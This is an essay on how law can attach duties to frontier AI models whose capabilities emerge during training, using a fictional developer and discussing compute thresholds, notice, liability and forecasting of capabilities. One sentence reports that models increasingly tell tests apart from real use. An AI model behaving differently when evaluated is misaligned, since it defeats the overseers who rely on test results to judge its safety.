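# Regulating AI before its capabilities are known: requirements before, during and after training

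## How a frontier model is trained and what a legal requirement must settle

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable existing ones. It gets its abilities from training, not from code its developer writes by hand. During training, computers repeatedly adjust billions of numbers, called parameters, to make the model better at a task such as predicting text. A capability here is anything the model can do when someone prompts it, gives it tools or trains it further with reasonable effort, whether or not the developer intended it. Some capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping to make biological weapons, are called dangerous because they could contribute to severe harm.

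Lawmakers have begun to place duties on the developers of these models, and it seems sensible to reserve the heavier duties for models with dangerous capabilities. But capabilities can emerge unpredictably during training, so *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that requirements for systems with certain capabilities make little sense before training. Whether this is right depends on what a developer knows at each stage of making a model and what a legal requirement consists of.

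### One model, from plan to release

Suppose a fictional developer, Larkfield, plans to train a model called Heron, with 2 × 10¹¹ (200 billion) parameters, on 10¹³ (ten trillion) tokens, each a word or part of one. At 50 tokens per parameter, this is a fairly ordinary plan. A well-known 2022 estimate put the most economical ratio for training at about 20, but developers now go far past it, to hundreds or thousands according to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), because they accept higher training costs in return for a model that is cheaper to run.

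For a real project to set beside it, *K2-Horizon* (2026) is unusually useful, since the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published its training logs, intermediate versions and code along with the finished models. The team's largest model has 375 billion parameters and saw 15.1 trillion tokens in its main training run. (It is bigger than Heron on paper but lighter to train: only about 23 billion of its parameters work on any one token, whereas in Heron all of them do.)

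In the planning stage, Larkfield picks the model's size and design, gathers and filters data, and reserves chips for the months it will need them. Almost everything is still easy to change, but Larkfield can't observe Heron's capabilities because Heron doesn't exist yet. Its evidence comes from other models, including small ones it trains as experiments. Small runs are good at settling technical questions. For example, the K2 Team first planned to train its largest model on 67 million tokens per step. It tested scaled-down versions of that figure on three small models, found that half the amount gave a lower training loss each time (loss measures how badly a model predicts text), and halved the planned figure. It also chose its mix of data by predicting benchmark scores at full scale. Larkfield can make such forecasts too, but it can be more confident about the training compute, which is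 the total number of arithmetic operations that training will take, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) stresses that a developer can estimate this number before training. For Heron, a standard rule of thumb gives roughly 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Pretraining comes next. It is the first and usually broadest stage of training, in which Heron learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In this example, Heron's takes three months. Larkfield can now watch the loss fall day by day and test any checkpoint, which is a saved version of the unfinished model. The K2 Team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps and kept one for evaluation about every 5,000. Over a run of 450,000 steps, that provides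 a model to test after roughly every one per cent of the run.

Rewinding a training run or changing its data partway through is easy and routine. The K2 Team replaced its data mix just under halfway through, and forty times it discarded recent training and went back to an earlier checkpoint, mostly after a sudden jump in the loss. But if Larkfield decides in the second month that Heron should be half as big, it will generally have to start again, and it pays for the chips it reserved even when they are idle.

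Many developers now add a midtraining stage, which continues the same prediction task on more selective data, such as long documents, code and records of AI agents at work. It uses a small share of the training tokens (1.9 trillion, after 15.1 trillion, for the K2 Team) but affects what later training can achieve. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how the same recipe for later training greatly improved one family of models, Qwen, but failed entirely on another, Llama, whose midtraining had lacked material dense in reasoning. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) found that scores on a base model, the product before post-training, did not reliably track how well it did afterwards. They instead judged candidates by how they did after short, fixed rounds of fine-tuning. Testing an unfinished model therefore gives Larkfield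 only part of what it wants to know, and finding out what the model could become requires training it a bit further and testing it again.

Post-training turns the raw text predictor into a usable product. It includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful attempts at a task. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them. The K2 Team spent 13.3 days on this stage for its largest model. It trained separate versions for search, scientific reasoning and three other domains, merged them, tested the result and patched the gaps it found. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pretraining, and about 14% in the largest typical case they knew. They also reported that post-training enhancements could improve a model as much as a 5- to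 20-fold increase in training compute would. The compute share has probably grown since, given that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains increasingly to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use. Capabilities can change a lot in a couple of weeks of post-training, and Larkfield can redo a disappointing round from the same base model without repeating pretraining.

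Larkfield now runs its final tests on Heron, including tests for dangerous capabilities. It knows more about the model than at any earlier stage, but its knowledge is still incomplete. The same report warns of an "evaluation gap" between test results and performance in real use, and adds that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Larkfield's engineers may meanwhile start using Heron inside the company, whether or not it is ever released, and outsiders generally learn little about such use. Larkfield cannot recover the money it spent on training, but as long as Heron stays inside the company and nobody has stolen a copy, it can still retrain the model, limit it to a few staff or drop it.

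Release removes some of those options. If Larkfield runs Heron on its own servers and sells access, it can add safeguards or withdraw the model later. If it publishes the parameters for download, it cannot recall them, and other people can modify them. Heron's capabilities will also keep changing as Larkfield updates the model and customers build software around it. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a model can do more without further training if someone pays for repeated attempts or longer chains of reasoning, sometimes at a cost comparable to a small training run.

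### The parts of a legal requirement

A rule for Heron must be much more specific than "dangerous models should be safe". *IG Parser* (2025), a paper on software that splits rules into their grammatical parts, uses the example that drivers must stop in front of the stop line when the light is red. This rule contains an actor (drivers), a duty word (must), an action (stop), a condition that triggers the duty (the red light) and a limit on how to perform the action (in front of the line). Rules often also include a consequence for disobedience. The Regulatory Review's *Regulation's Four Core Components* (2012) instead divides regulation into regulator, target, command and consequences. Neither scheme treats the deadline as a separate part. AI rules need it to be one, so it is more useful to divide them into who must comply, what triggers the duty, what they must do and by when.

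The regulatee is whoever must comply. This is usually the developer, though a company that modifies Heron after release might be one too. The trigger is the fact that makes the requirement apply. It could be a figure in a plan, such as training compute above a set amount (a compute threshold), or something that can be learned only from the model itself, such as a capability shown in a test. The action might be notifying a regulator, assessing risks, or protecting the parameters against theft. The deadline may fall anywhere from planning to years after release. Schuett and colleagues say that regulatees must be able to work out whether a rule applies to their systems before they have to comply.

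Triggers are seldom the thing a lawmaker cares about. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2007), in *Regulation by generalization*, retell an example from the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Shipwrecked property with altered markings was so often loot that the law could punish mere possession of it, although the markings had occasionally disappeared for innocent reasons. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases that its purpose gives no reason to cover, such as these innocent ones, and under-inclusive when it misses cases that it ought to cover. Judith Wagner DeCew, reviewing Schauer's book *Playing by the Rules*, gives the example of a drinking ban below 21, which misses the people over 21 who cannot drink responsibly. It also covers some nineteen-year-olds who can. Schauer does not consider such rules defective for that reason, though the mismatches raise the question of whether to keep or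 revise them.

A duty triggered by 10²⁵ FLOP would apply to Heron even if Heron turned out to be harmless, and would miss a smaller model trained mainly on virology. A lower threshold would miss fewer dangerous models but cover more harmless ones. Schuett and colleagues expect that cautious regimes will tend to cover too many models and permissive ones too few.

### Three moments

At a traffic light, three things happen almost at once: the light turns red, the driver can see that it is red, and the driver has to stop. With a frontier model, months can separate when the condition that triggers a legal duty is met, when the developer can know that it has been or will be met, and when the developer has to comply. These events can also happen in a different order.

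The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition or *it becomes known that it will*. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore tell developers to estimate their compute before the large training run begins. Heron, which uses 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, crosses the threshold around day 75 of a 90-day run. Larkfield can know this before the run starts, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing, long before day 75. That deadline can still fall after training starts, as it would if Larkfield completed its estimate the day before the run.

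Suppose a law requires developers to protect a model's parameters against theft if the model can find and exploit software flaws without human help. Heron acquires that capability at some step of pretraining or post-training, without any clear sign that it has. Larkfield can confirm the capability only if it has a checkpoint to test and a test good enough to bring the capability out. It therefore finds out later, perhaps by days if it tests often and by months if it waits until the end of training. The delay may be longer than it looks, because a capability includes what modest further training would bring out, so Heron may have it before an ordinary test of the checkpoint would show anything. The legislature chooses the third moment, when the duty begins.

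The middle moment depends on what a developer *can* know, because a rule based on actual knowledge would give Larkfield a reason not to look. The rule need not require certainty either. The European Commission may require notice once a developer can "reasonably foresee" that its model is "reasonably likely" to meet the condition. A lawmaker can move the middle moment earlier by accepting weaker evidence, but the rule would then cover some models that never meet the condition.

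### "Pretraining" and "before training"

Writers use "pre-training" in two senses, which causes needless confusion. Schuett and colleagues use "pre-training requirements" to mean requirements that apply before training, while Heim and Koessler, writing in the same year, use "pre-training" to mean the large training run itself. Leonie Koessler co-wrote both papers. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggest "pre-training risk assessments" as a possible safety standard, but the phrase alone does not show which sense they mean.

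For Heron, the two readings may refer to points three months apart, with most of the budget spent in between. Before pretraining starts, an assessor has only plans, forecasts and other models to go on, but during pretraining or at the end, the assessor can test Heron itself. It is safer to use "pretraining" only for the technical stage and to write "requirement before training" for a legal duty that falls due before the training run starts.

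"Before training" must also be defined, because developers train small experimental models first. The European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pretraining run, which excludes those experiments. That run is also the natural reference point for a requirement that applies before training. "After training" has a less clear boundary. The Commission counts all later development by the same company, before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. If Larkfield fine-tunes Heron again a year after selling it, Heron is back in training.

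## The argument against capability-based requirements before training

*From Principles to Rules* argues in a single sentence that capability-based requirements make little sense before training. Schuett and colleagues use it to illustrate a broader point, that regulatees must be able to tell if a rule applies before they have to comply with it, whether compliance is due before, during or after training.

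Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. Notice: a duty should bind only those who can know in time that it applies to them.
2. Presence: a capability-based duty applies to a developer only if the finished model has the capability.
3. Ignorance: before training, the developer cannot know whether the finished model will have it.

If all three are true, a capability-based duty should not fall due before training.

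The argument works only if "know" means the same thing in the notice premise as in the ignorance premise. If it means certainty, the ignorance premise is almost trivially true, since nobody is certain how a training run will turn out, but the notice premise is far too strong. Employers, for example, have duties that depend on whether an applicant's papers are genuine, and they are rarely certain of that. If "know" means something like reasonable confidence, the notice premise is plausible, but the ignorance premise becomes an empirical claim about forecasting that might be true for some capabilities and false for others.

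The notice premise also depends on the words "in time". If a duty requires Larkfield to build a secure data centre, and building one takes nine months, then learning about a capability on day 60 of training leaves too little time to meet a deadline on day 74. The premise therefore concerns the gap between the evidence and the deadline. That gap tends to be widest before training, but it can be too wide at other times.

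The argument only rules out using a capability as the trigger for a duty before training. A capability can still be the reason for the duty if the law ties it to something Larkfield knows at that stage, such as its planned compute. Schuett and colleagues go on to describe regimes that use a compute threshold as a first filter. Developers above the threshold must assess their models' risks, and the results determine whether further requirements apply. A year earlier, Anderljung and colleagues had noted that regulation may cover development as well as release, so they wanted it to be possible to determine whether a planned model is covered before anyone builds it, for example from its data, algorithms and compute. A law could even make the trigger a letter from the regulator that names Heron. Larkfield would know whether it had received the letter, although the regulator would then have to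 guess what Heron will be able to do.

### Knowing the law and knowing the facts

The notice premise resembles the familiar legal principle that rules should be public and made in advance, so that people can follow them. Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, set out eight conditions for governing people through enacted rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016), he wanted rules to be general, public, prospective, coherent, clear, stable and practicable, and officials to act in line with them.

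It is hard to say which of these conditions a capability-based duty would violate. A legislature could publish a statute years before Larkfield starts planning Heron. The statute could cover models that can find and exploit software flaws without human help, and define that capability by a precise test. It could require developers to train such models in a facility hardened against theft, which must be ready the day before training starts. This statute would be public, prospective and clear. Larkfield could understand every word of it and still not know whether it needs the facility, because it would not yet know whether Heron will have the capability.

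"Practicable" comes closest, but Larkfield can always obey by building the facility anyway. Fuller made a similar objection to strict liability (liability without fault), saying that it demands the impossible. Gardner (2014), in *Some Rule-of-Law Anxieties about Strict Liability in Private Law*, replies that people can nearly always avoid such liability. Someone whose explosives killed a bystander could have bought less dynamite, but she lacked assurance, meaning some way to make sure at the time that she would not become liable. Larkfield has that assurance, because building the facility guarantees compliance. It would be worse off under a flat ban on training models with the capability, since it could then be sure of obeying only by training nothing that might acquire it.

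The reasons behind Fuller's list support the notice premise better than the list itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that laws both set requirements for citizens and instruct officials what to do when citizens fail to comply. A secret or retroactive law can still instruct officials. Similarly, under the imaginary statute, an inspector can test Heron after training, find the capability, check when the facility should have been ready and issue a fine. The statute guides the inspector well but gives Larkfield very little guidance. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought rules should let people foresee "with fair certainty" how the authorities will use their coercive powers, so that they can plan their affairs. That is a modest standard, but before training Larkfield may well be unable to foresee even that much.

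American courts enforce a narrower principle. In 2004 the Federal Communications Commission, which polices indecency on US television and radio, announced that even a single fleeting expletive could be indecent. It then applied the new policy to broadcasts from 2002 and 2003, including a brief shot of nudity for which it ordered 45 stations to pay $27,500 each. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the broadcasters had not received fair notice. Two of the three broadcasts were awards shows at which celebrities swore in unscripted remarks that the network presumably didn't foresee, but the Court based its reasoning on the change of policy, not on that surprise. The Court also explained that a regulation is vague when it is unclear which fact must be proved, not merely when an incriminating fact may be hard to prove.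 That remark concerns proof in court, whereas Larkfield's trouble is with foresight, but the imaginary statute probably wouldn't count as vague either, because everyone knows which fact matters even if they don't yet know whether it will be true.

The EU principle of legal certainty comes closer to supporting the argument. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) quotes the Court of Justice of the European Union as requiring that rules enable people "to know precisely the extent of the obligations which are imposed on them". People must also be able to act on that knowledge. Larkfield can't, but the quoted passage doesn't make clear whether the court was thinking of uncertain facts or only of unclear rules.

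Schuett turns such principles into a checklist for legal definitions, and two of its items, precision and practicability, bear on the notice premise. A definition is precise if one can clearly determine whether a case falls under it, a criterion Schuett traces to legal certainty and the US vagueness doctrine. It is practicable if one can do so with little effort, from the information people typically have. Schuett classes practicability as good legislative practice, which is weaker than a binding legal principle. The notice premise is essentially the requirement that a definition be practicable by a certain date. That requirement is probably best seen as sound advice to lawmakers that courts would enforce only in part.

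The same checklist nonetheless rates definitions based on capabilities as both precise and practicable. The reason lies in its examples, which include the ability to interact physically with the environment and the ability to make decisions without human involvement. An engineer can tell from the drawings whether a robot will have hands, but nobody can tell from Heron's parameter count how skilled it will be at hacking. The argument of Schuett and colleagues therefore applies only to capabilities that training may or may not produce, and not to those that developers deliberately design in and can count on getting.

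### Needless compliance and unwitting breach

When the scope of a rule is uncertain, companies may do too much out of caution, or do too little by accident and be punished for it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* makes this point about laws that leave "frontier model" undefined, and adds that the public is harmed too, through weaker protection, higher enforcement costs and more litigation. Even a clear definition has the same effects on companies if it depends on a fact nobody can know yet.

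Suppose the hardened facility costs Larkfield an extra $30 million, and the fine for training a covered model without one is $150 million. If Larkfield builds the facility and Heron turns out to be bad at hacking, Larkfield has wasted $30 million. If it doesn't build the facility and Heron turns out to be good at hacking, Larkfield has been in breach since before training began and can't fix this because the deadline has passed. A company that cares only about money will build the facility when the chance of the capability, multiplied by the fine, exceeds the facility's cost, which here means a chance above 20%. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, that threshold rises to 40%.

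The statute covers developers whose models will have the capability, but it changes the behaviour of developers who think their models are likely to have it, and these are not always the same developers. A cautious developer pays for the facility even if its model turns out to be harmless. An optimistic developer trains on ordinary servers, and if its model turns out to be dangerous, it is fined only after the parameters have been exposed to theft for months.

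Almost any law causes some needless caution. Gardner describes organisations that ban nuts from schools or skating from parks because they fear negligence claims, although the law requires only reasonable steps. A lawyer could tell such a school that its ban is unnecessary, but couldn't tell Larkfield whether its precautions are excessive, because that depends on a training run that hasn't started.

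If a capability is dangerous enough, the public might need every developer to build the facility as a precaution. A lawmaker who wants that result can require the facility for all frontier training runs, without making the requirement depend on a predicted capability. Developers would then know what was required of them, and even those who expected their models to lack the capability would have to build the facility.

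### Negligence and strict liability

The notice premise fits awkwardly with existing law, which often binds people who have no idea that they are doing anything wrong. In negligence, the most common example, people who fail to take reasonable care can be liable for the resulting injuries even if it never occurred to them that they were being careless. They may also be unable to look up what care the law demanded. Gardner thinks that much of negligence law comes close to requiring people simply to do the right thing, and that such vagueness would be intolerable in criminal law.

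A defender of the notice premise can reply that negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have foreseen. If Larkfield filled Heron's training data with papers on dangerous viruses and took no precautions, a court could ask whether a reasonable developer would have seen the danger in those plans. It would judge Larkfield's care by the evidence available at the time, regardless of how Heron turned out. This reply seems right because, although the standard is vague, Larkfield has access to the facts it applies to. Negligence rules out the notice premise only if the premise says that people must *actually* know about a duty to be bound by it.

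Strict liability is harder to reconcile with the premise. CALI's *Introduction to Strict Liability*, a US law textbook, explains that an injured person need only show that the defendant acted in a certain way and that the action caused the injury, regardless of fault or intent. In Gardner's account, the defendant can be liable even if she couldn't have known what she was doing. One of his examples is a driver who parks lawfully and becomes liable because someone puts up a "no parking" sign while she is away.

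There are two standard ways to square this with the idea that law should guide people. Fuller suggested that strict liability for blasting works like "a kind of tax" on the activity. The law isn't commanding blasters never to hurt anyone, which they couldn't be sure of managing. It announces that whoever blasts will pay for the damage, and it needs only to make clear which activities carry the charge. Gardner adds that strict liability in private law nearly always arises within some activity that people can't help knowing they are engaged in, and that they could stay out of if they tried. Those who don't want to pay for blasting injuries can choose another business. A law that made Larkfield pay for any harm Heron causes would pass this test, because Larkfield can hardly fail to notice that it is training a frontier model. (American courts also require that the activity be uncommon. Shavell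 (2018) criticises this restriction because it exempts widespread dangerous activities such as hunting and construction. Few companies train frontier models, but vast numbers of people use them.)

Compensation also differs from a fine because the loss from an injury has to fall on somebody, so any extra protection a court gives the defendant comes at the expense of the injured person. Gardner argues that private law can therefore tolerate more unpredictability than criminal law. If a regulator declines to fine Larkfield for lacking a hardened facility, and nobody has stolen anything, no victim goes uncompensated. Such a fine isn't quite criminal punishment, but it looks closer to that than to compensation.

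However, if being able to stay out of the activity gives blasters enough assurance, it should also give Larkfield enough, since Larkfield could escape every capability-based duty by not training frontier models, or by always complying. Unfairness to Larkfield therefore can't be the whole objection to the imaginary statute. A better objection is that the capability comes too late to be a useful trigger. The injury in a strict liability case determines who receives the money and how much, whereas the capability under the statute appears after Larkfield has decided whether to build, and only separates the developers who didn't build into the lucky and the unlucky.

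An economist might disagree, since Larkfield can take the prospect of a fine into account before training. Larkfield also knows more about its plans than any regulator does, and a rule that makes it risk a fine on its own forecast puts that knowledge to use. This is probably the best defence of a capability-based requirement before training, but it works only if Larkfield forecasts competently, inspectors catch most breaches and Larkfield can pay. Larkfield may be unable to pay if the fine has to reflect the harm at stake, because Schuett and colleagues warn that the harm frontier AI does to outsiders could exceed what developers can compensate. The defence is also strongest where developers can forecast capabilities well, which is where the premise that capabilities are unknown before training is weakest. If Larkfield has no idea what Heron will be able to do, it has no private knowledge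 for the rule to use.

### Duties to find out and duties that wait

A duty to investigate is consistent with the notice premise, even though it binds people who don't yet know the fact the lawmaker cares about. If the rule is "If you train a model with more than this much compute, test it for dangerous capabilities," Larkfield can check in advance whether it applies, and the rule requires Larkfield to find out what it doesn't know. The sequence that Schuett and colleagues describe, from compute threshold to risk assessment to further requirements, works this way, because each step depends on something the developer already knows or has just learned. But an assessment before training can only forecast Heron's capabilities, so any further duty that depends on its actual capabilities has to wait.

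Some duties are conditional, such as "if you find that your model can exploit software flaws without human help, stop training it". Larkfield knows from the start that it is subject to this rule, so it can plan for it by scheduling tests, deciding who has the authority to halt the run and setting money aside for idle chips. Larkfield has to stop only if it finds the capability, so it will know about the capability when the duty to stop applies. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a duty of this kind for release. The results of a risk assessment should determine whether a developer deploys a model and with what safeguards, if any.

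The original argument is therefore only about when a duty falls due. It does not show that no rule about capabilities can bind a developer before training. A lawmaker can go further and make the preparation itself compulsory, with a rule such as "before you train a frontier model, write down what you will do if it turns out to be able to exploit software flaws". Larkfield would know exactly when this rule applied, because the capability is part of what the developer must plan for, not the condition that triggers the duty.

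### Attaching the rule to the risk

The presence premise holds for only some rules, because a lawmaker can choose to regulate the *chance* of a capability. Anderljung and colleagues define frontier models as those that "could" have dangerous capabilities. They explain that limiting the definition to models that "do" have them would be too narrow, since many of the practices they propose apply before anyone knows what a model can do. Suppose a developer had to build the hardened facility whenever the evidence showed at least a 10% chance that a planned model would be able to exploit software flaws without help. That evidence exists before training. If Heron's chance is 15% on that evidence, Larkfield has to build the facility, and the rule was correctly applied even if Heron turns out to be harmless.

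Such a rule avoids this argument, but it covers many harmless models by design. If forecasts are accurate, nine out of ten models with a forecast probability of exactly 10% will never have the capability. Few people object to requiring fire escapes, even though most buildings never catch fire. Covering harmless models can also be reasonable, depending on how burdensome the precaution is and how severe the harm would be.

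The other difficulty is that nobody can observe whether a model had a 10% chance of acquiring a capability. If Larkfield estimates 5% and Heron then acquires the capability, the estimate might still have been good, because things with a 5% chance do happen. An inspector would have to judge the reasoning behind the estimate, and a competent forecaster at the regulator might have estimated 20%. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that risk is even harder to measure than capabilities, which are much harder to measure than compute. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues knew of no rigorous method for determining in advance whether a planned model would have broad and sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

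The notice problem therefore partly returns, because Larkfield knows what its evidence is but not what probability the regulator will infer from it. The Supreme Court's distinction now counts against the rule, since it is unclear which fact must be proved. Lawmakers can reduce the uncertainty by prescribing how developers must make the forecast, by leaving courts to interpret phrases such as "could reasonably be expected", or by using an easily checked proxy for the risk. Anderljung and colleagues expect any definition to cover too much, so they want clear exemptions for models that have no reasonable probability of being dangerous.

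A lawmaker might also regulate products because their effects are unknown. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* cites a US law that prohibits companies from manufacturing a "new chemical substance" without a licence. A substance is new if it isn't on a list kept by the Environmental Protection Agency, so a manufacturer can check whether the law applies without knowing whether the substance is toxic. Not knowing what a product will do can therefore be a good trigger for regulation if there is something like this list to consult, but there is no obvious equivalent for AI models.

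### Three developers

How persuasive the argument is depends a good deal on why the developer doesn't know what its model will be able to do.

Suppose first that Larkfield *wants* Heron to be the best hacker in the world. It collects examples of successful attacks, builds practice networks and rewards Heron for breaking into them. Larkfield can't be certain that Heron will have the capability, because the attempt could fail. If knowledge means certainty, Larkfield could use the argument even here. That is a good reason not to read the argument that way, since Larkfield can't reasonably claim to be surprised by a rule that applies to what it is trying to make.

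The simplest solution is to base the requirement on what a developer intends to build. Executive Order 14110 on AI, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump has since revoked, imposed reporting duties on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" certain powerful models. Larkfield knows its own intentions before training, and the duty would apply even if the project failed. Anderljung and colleagues take a similar approach to narrow models built for dangerous purposes. They cite researchers who asked a drug-discovery system for the most toxic molecules it could find and got more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. They argue that existing laws should already cover people who deliberately create such models, and that legislators should urgently amend the laws where they don't.

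Developers' aims are less clear-cut with general-purpose models. The skills that make a model good at writing and debugging code also help it find flaws in other people's software. Larkfield might intend only to build a model that programs well, while expecting it to be good at hacking too. If the law covers only what developers intend, it doesn't cover Larkfield. If it also covers side effects they foresee, it probably covers most companies that train frontier models to write code, and lawmakers might as well name that activity in the law.

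The argument is strongest when a capability is unexpected. Suppose that Larkfield trains Heron mainly for translation and legal drafting, and a test in the third month shows that Heron can break into well-defended networks. Under the imaginary statute, Larkfield has been in breach since the day before training, and it could not have known this however careful it was. All it can learn from the fine is to build the facility every time, and the legislature could have told it to do that at the outset.

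Larkfield had no reason to expect this particular capability, but it did have reason to think that a frontier model might acquire some dangerous capability that nobody had planned. A general duty to train frontier models securely would therefore not have surprised it. A duty that starts with the test result, such as having to secure the parameters within a set number of days, would also be fair. If someone steals Heron before that deadline and uses it to attack a hospital, a strict liability rule could still make Larkfield compensate the victims, even though Larkfield did nothing wrong.

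In the last case, Larkfield suspects that Heron will be dangerous and would rather not find out. It cancels the tests and tells its engineers not to write down any forecasts. This is the easiest way to comply with a rule like "if you find the capability, stop", so a lawmaker who writes such a rule should also require developers to look for the capability. Cancelling a test would then itself be a breach, and Larkfield would know it was committing one. Strict liability for harm also removes the advantage of not knowing, because it applies regardless of what the developer knew or did to find out. However, it takes effect only after someone has been hurt.

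Before training, it is harder to say what Larkfield has done wrong by not investigating what Heron will be able to do. There is no model to test yet, so all Larkfield can fail to do is make a forecast. If a careful forecast would have shown a 60% chance that Heron could break into networks, Larkfield has kept important information from itself and the regulator. But if a forecast would have shown nothing useful, Larkfield knows no less than a diligent competitor that made one, and it would be strange to punish only Larkfield. How much a developer can be blamed for not making a forecast therefore depends on how much the forecast would have revealed.

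## How far capabilities can be predicted before training

If the ignorance premise means that people cannot be reasonably confident before training about what a model will do, then its truth depends on how well they can forecast this. AI companies and outside researchers have tried to make such forecasts for several years, with mixed results.

### Unintended, unpredicted and sudden

People who say that a capability "emerged" may mean that the developer didn't intend it, that nobody predicted it, or that it appeared suddenly as models grew. Any of these can be true without the others. If Larkfield trains Heron on code and correctly expects it to learn hacking as a side effect, the skill is predicted but unintended. Larkfield could also train Heron to hack with no idea whether the training will work, in which case it intends the skill without predicting it. A skill can also improve gradually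 over five generations of models and still surprise everyone because nobody tested for it.

A sudden jump in capability can still be predictable. A model that can read only ten pages at a time will fail every question about the last page of a twelve-page contract. A developer who doubles the limit can predict that the score on those questions will rise sharply.

Only the lack of prediction bears directly on the premise that an AI's capabilities are unknown before training. Suddenness matters indirectly, because most forecasters extrapolate from past scores, and extrapolating from scores of zero does not predict a jump.

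### Why loss is easy to predict

Pretraining loss is the most predictable property of a language model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The model's loss is the average over every token in a test text, also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

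Scaling laws are formulas for how the loss falls as developers use more parameters, data and compute. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain at any scale, since nobody can predict text perfectly. With Heron's 2 × 10¹¹ parameters and 10¹³ tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.84. A model with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the tokens would use only 1% of the compute and reach a loss of about 2.00. Larkfield's data and design differ from DeepMind's, so it would have to find its own constants by training a series of small models and fitting a curve to their losses. It would then extend the curve to Heron's size.

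The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict GPT-4's final loss on a body of internal code. The prediction was very accurate. OpenAI made it shortly after the training run started but used no results from the run, so it could have made the same prediction before training began.

Loss is easier to forecast than a particular skill because it is an average over a vast number of small predictions. A model may improve at French verbs and chess notation at different times, but the average still falls smoothly. Finding a flaw in a web browser depends on a tiny fraction of those predictions, so Heron could get much better at finding flaws without visibly changing the average. Loss also measures only how well the model predicts text before post-training, which teaches it to use tools and work through long tasks.

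### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic drew attention to this contrast in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. One of their examples was three-digit addition in the GPT-3 family. Models with up to 6 billion parameters got fewer than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. The smaller models' scores gave little reason to expect the last figure, although the loss fell smoothly across the same range.

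Jason Wei and colleagues collected many more cases that year in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that one could not predict it simply by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They plotted test scores against training compute for several families of models and found that scores often stayed near chance and then rose sharply. In one test, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than chance even at their largest sizes, around 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Until Google's PaLM beat chance at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it would have been reasonable to conclude that scale would never help on this test.

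*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 reply by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If a test gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit, a model can improve for a long time before its score moves. When the three researchers rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the improvement looked smooth. With larger test sets, they also found that small models were already doing better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, one requiring an exact match and the other the right choice from a list. They also made image models seem to acquire abilities suddenly by scoring them in a similarly harsh way.

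Their reply convincingly explains where many of the jumps come from, but all-or-nothing scores still matter. An attack program with one wrong instruction usually fails, and a lawmaker worried about hacking cares whether the attack works. Partial-credit scores are useful to that lawmaker only if a forecaster can use them to predict complete success.

### A task with ten steps

Suppose a cyberattack has ten steps, a failure at any step ruins it, and a model has the same independent chance of succeeding at each. If that chance is 0.6, the model completes the whole attack with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. This probability rises to about 0.11 at 0.8 per step, 0.35 at 0.9, and 0.60 at 0.95. Steady improvement at each step therefore makes the ability to complete the attack seem to appear suddenly. A developer that tested the weakest of these models on the whole attack 50 times would most likely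 see no successes.

Larkfield can make a better prediction by grading each step. If its small experimental models succeed at 60% and then 70% of the steps, it can extend that trend to Heron and work out how often Heron would complete the whole attack. Suppose the trend points to 75% of the steps, give or take 3 percentage points. Heron would then complete the attack between 4% and 8% of the time. If a legal duty applies to models that complete the attack at least half the time, Larkfield can be confident that Heron will stay below that threshold.

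If the forecast is instead 0.92, still give or take 0.03, Heron's success rate on the whole attack could be anywhere from 31% to 60%, and Larkfield doesn't know which side of the line it will be on. Heron needs a success rate of about 0.933 per step to complete the whole attack half the time, and near that rate an error of one percentage point per step becomes an error of about five points for the whole attack. So a smooth hidden trend helps a developer predict whether a model will cross a legal line, but it helps least when the model will end up close to the line.

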